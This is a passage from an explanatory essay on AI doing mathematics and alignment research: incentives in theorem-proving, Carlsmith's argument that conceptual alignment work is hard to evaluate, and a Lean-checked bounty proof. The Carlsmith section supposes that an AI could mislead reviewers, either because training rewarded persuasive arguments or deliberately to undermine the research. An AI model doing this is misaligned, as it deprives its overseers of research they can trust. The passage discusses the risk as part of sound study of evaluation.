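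Whoever pays for the solving also influences which problems are chosen. Kontorovich said that AI companies value theorems because they are good marketing. That motive favours famous problems with clear answers over worries about AI that nobody has yet managed to state. Torres reports that 25 Fields Medalists signed a declaration in September calling the companies' benchmark-driven approach "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics.

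### AI in conceptual alignment research

Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that an AI's conceptual alignment research will be harder to evaluate than its empirical work, because reviewers have to judge it mainly by thinking it over and experts often disagree. An AI could mislead reviewers by accident, because its training rewarded arguments that sounded convincing, or on purpose, if it was trying to undermine the research. Carlsmith therefore hoped to automate empirical work first and use the results, such as better ways to supervise AI systems, to make conceptual work safer to automate.

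The reviews of MIRI's papers settled questions about the proofs but not whether the problems were worth solving, which supports Carlsmith's view that evaluation is difficult. An AI that wrote ten times as many such papers could also write the proofs in Lean to make them easier to check, but the same few people would still have to judge the problems.

Carlsmith's order of work has a drawback, though. Experiments depend on concepts too, so a team that automates its experiments first may measure a badly defined kind of deception thousands of times. This is less of a problem if strange results lead people to revise the definition, as Beth Barnes's experiments did for debate.

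AI did the technical part of the natural latents bounty, a clear example of AI at work in conceptual alignment research. Lean had checked the proof, so nobody needed to trust the AI about whether the conjecture was true. But Wentworth and Lorell still had to decide whether a bound much weaker than the one they had asked for was useful to them.
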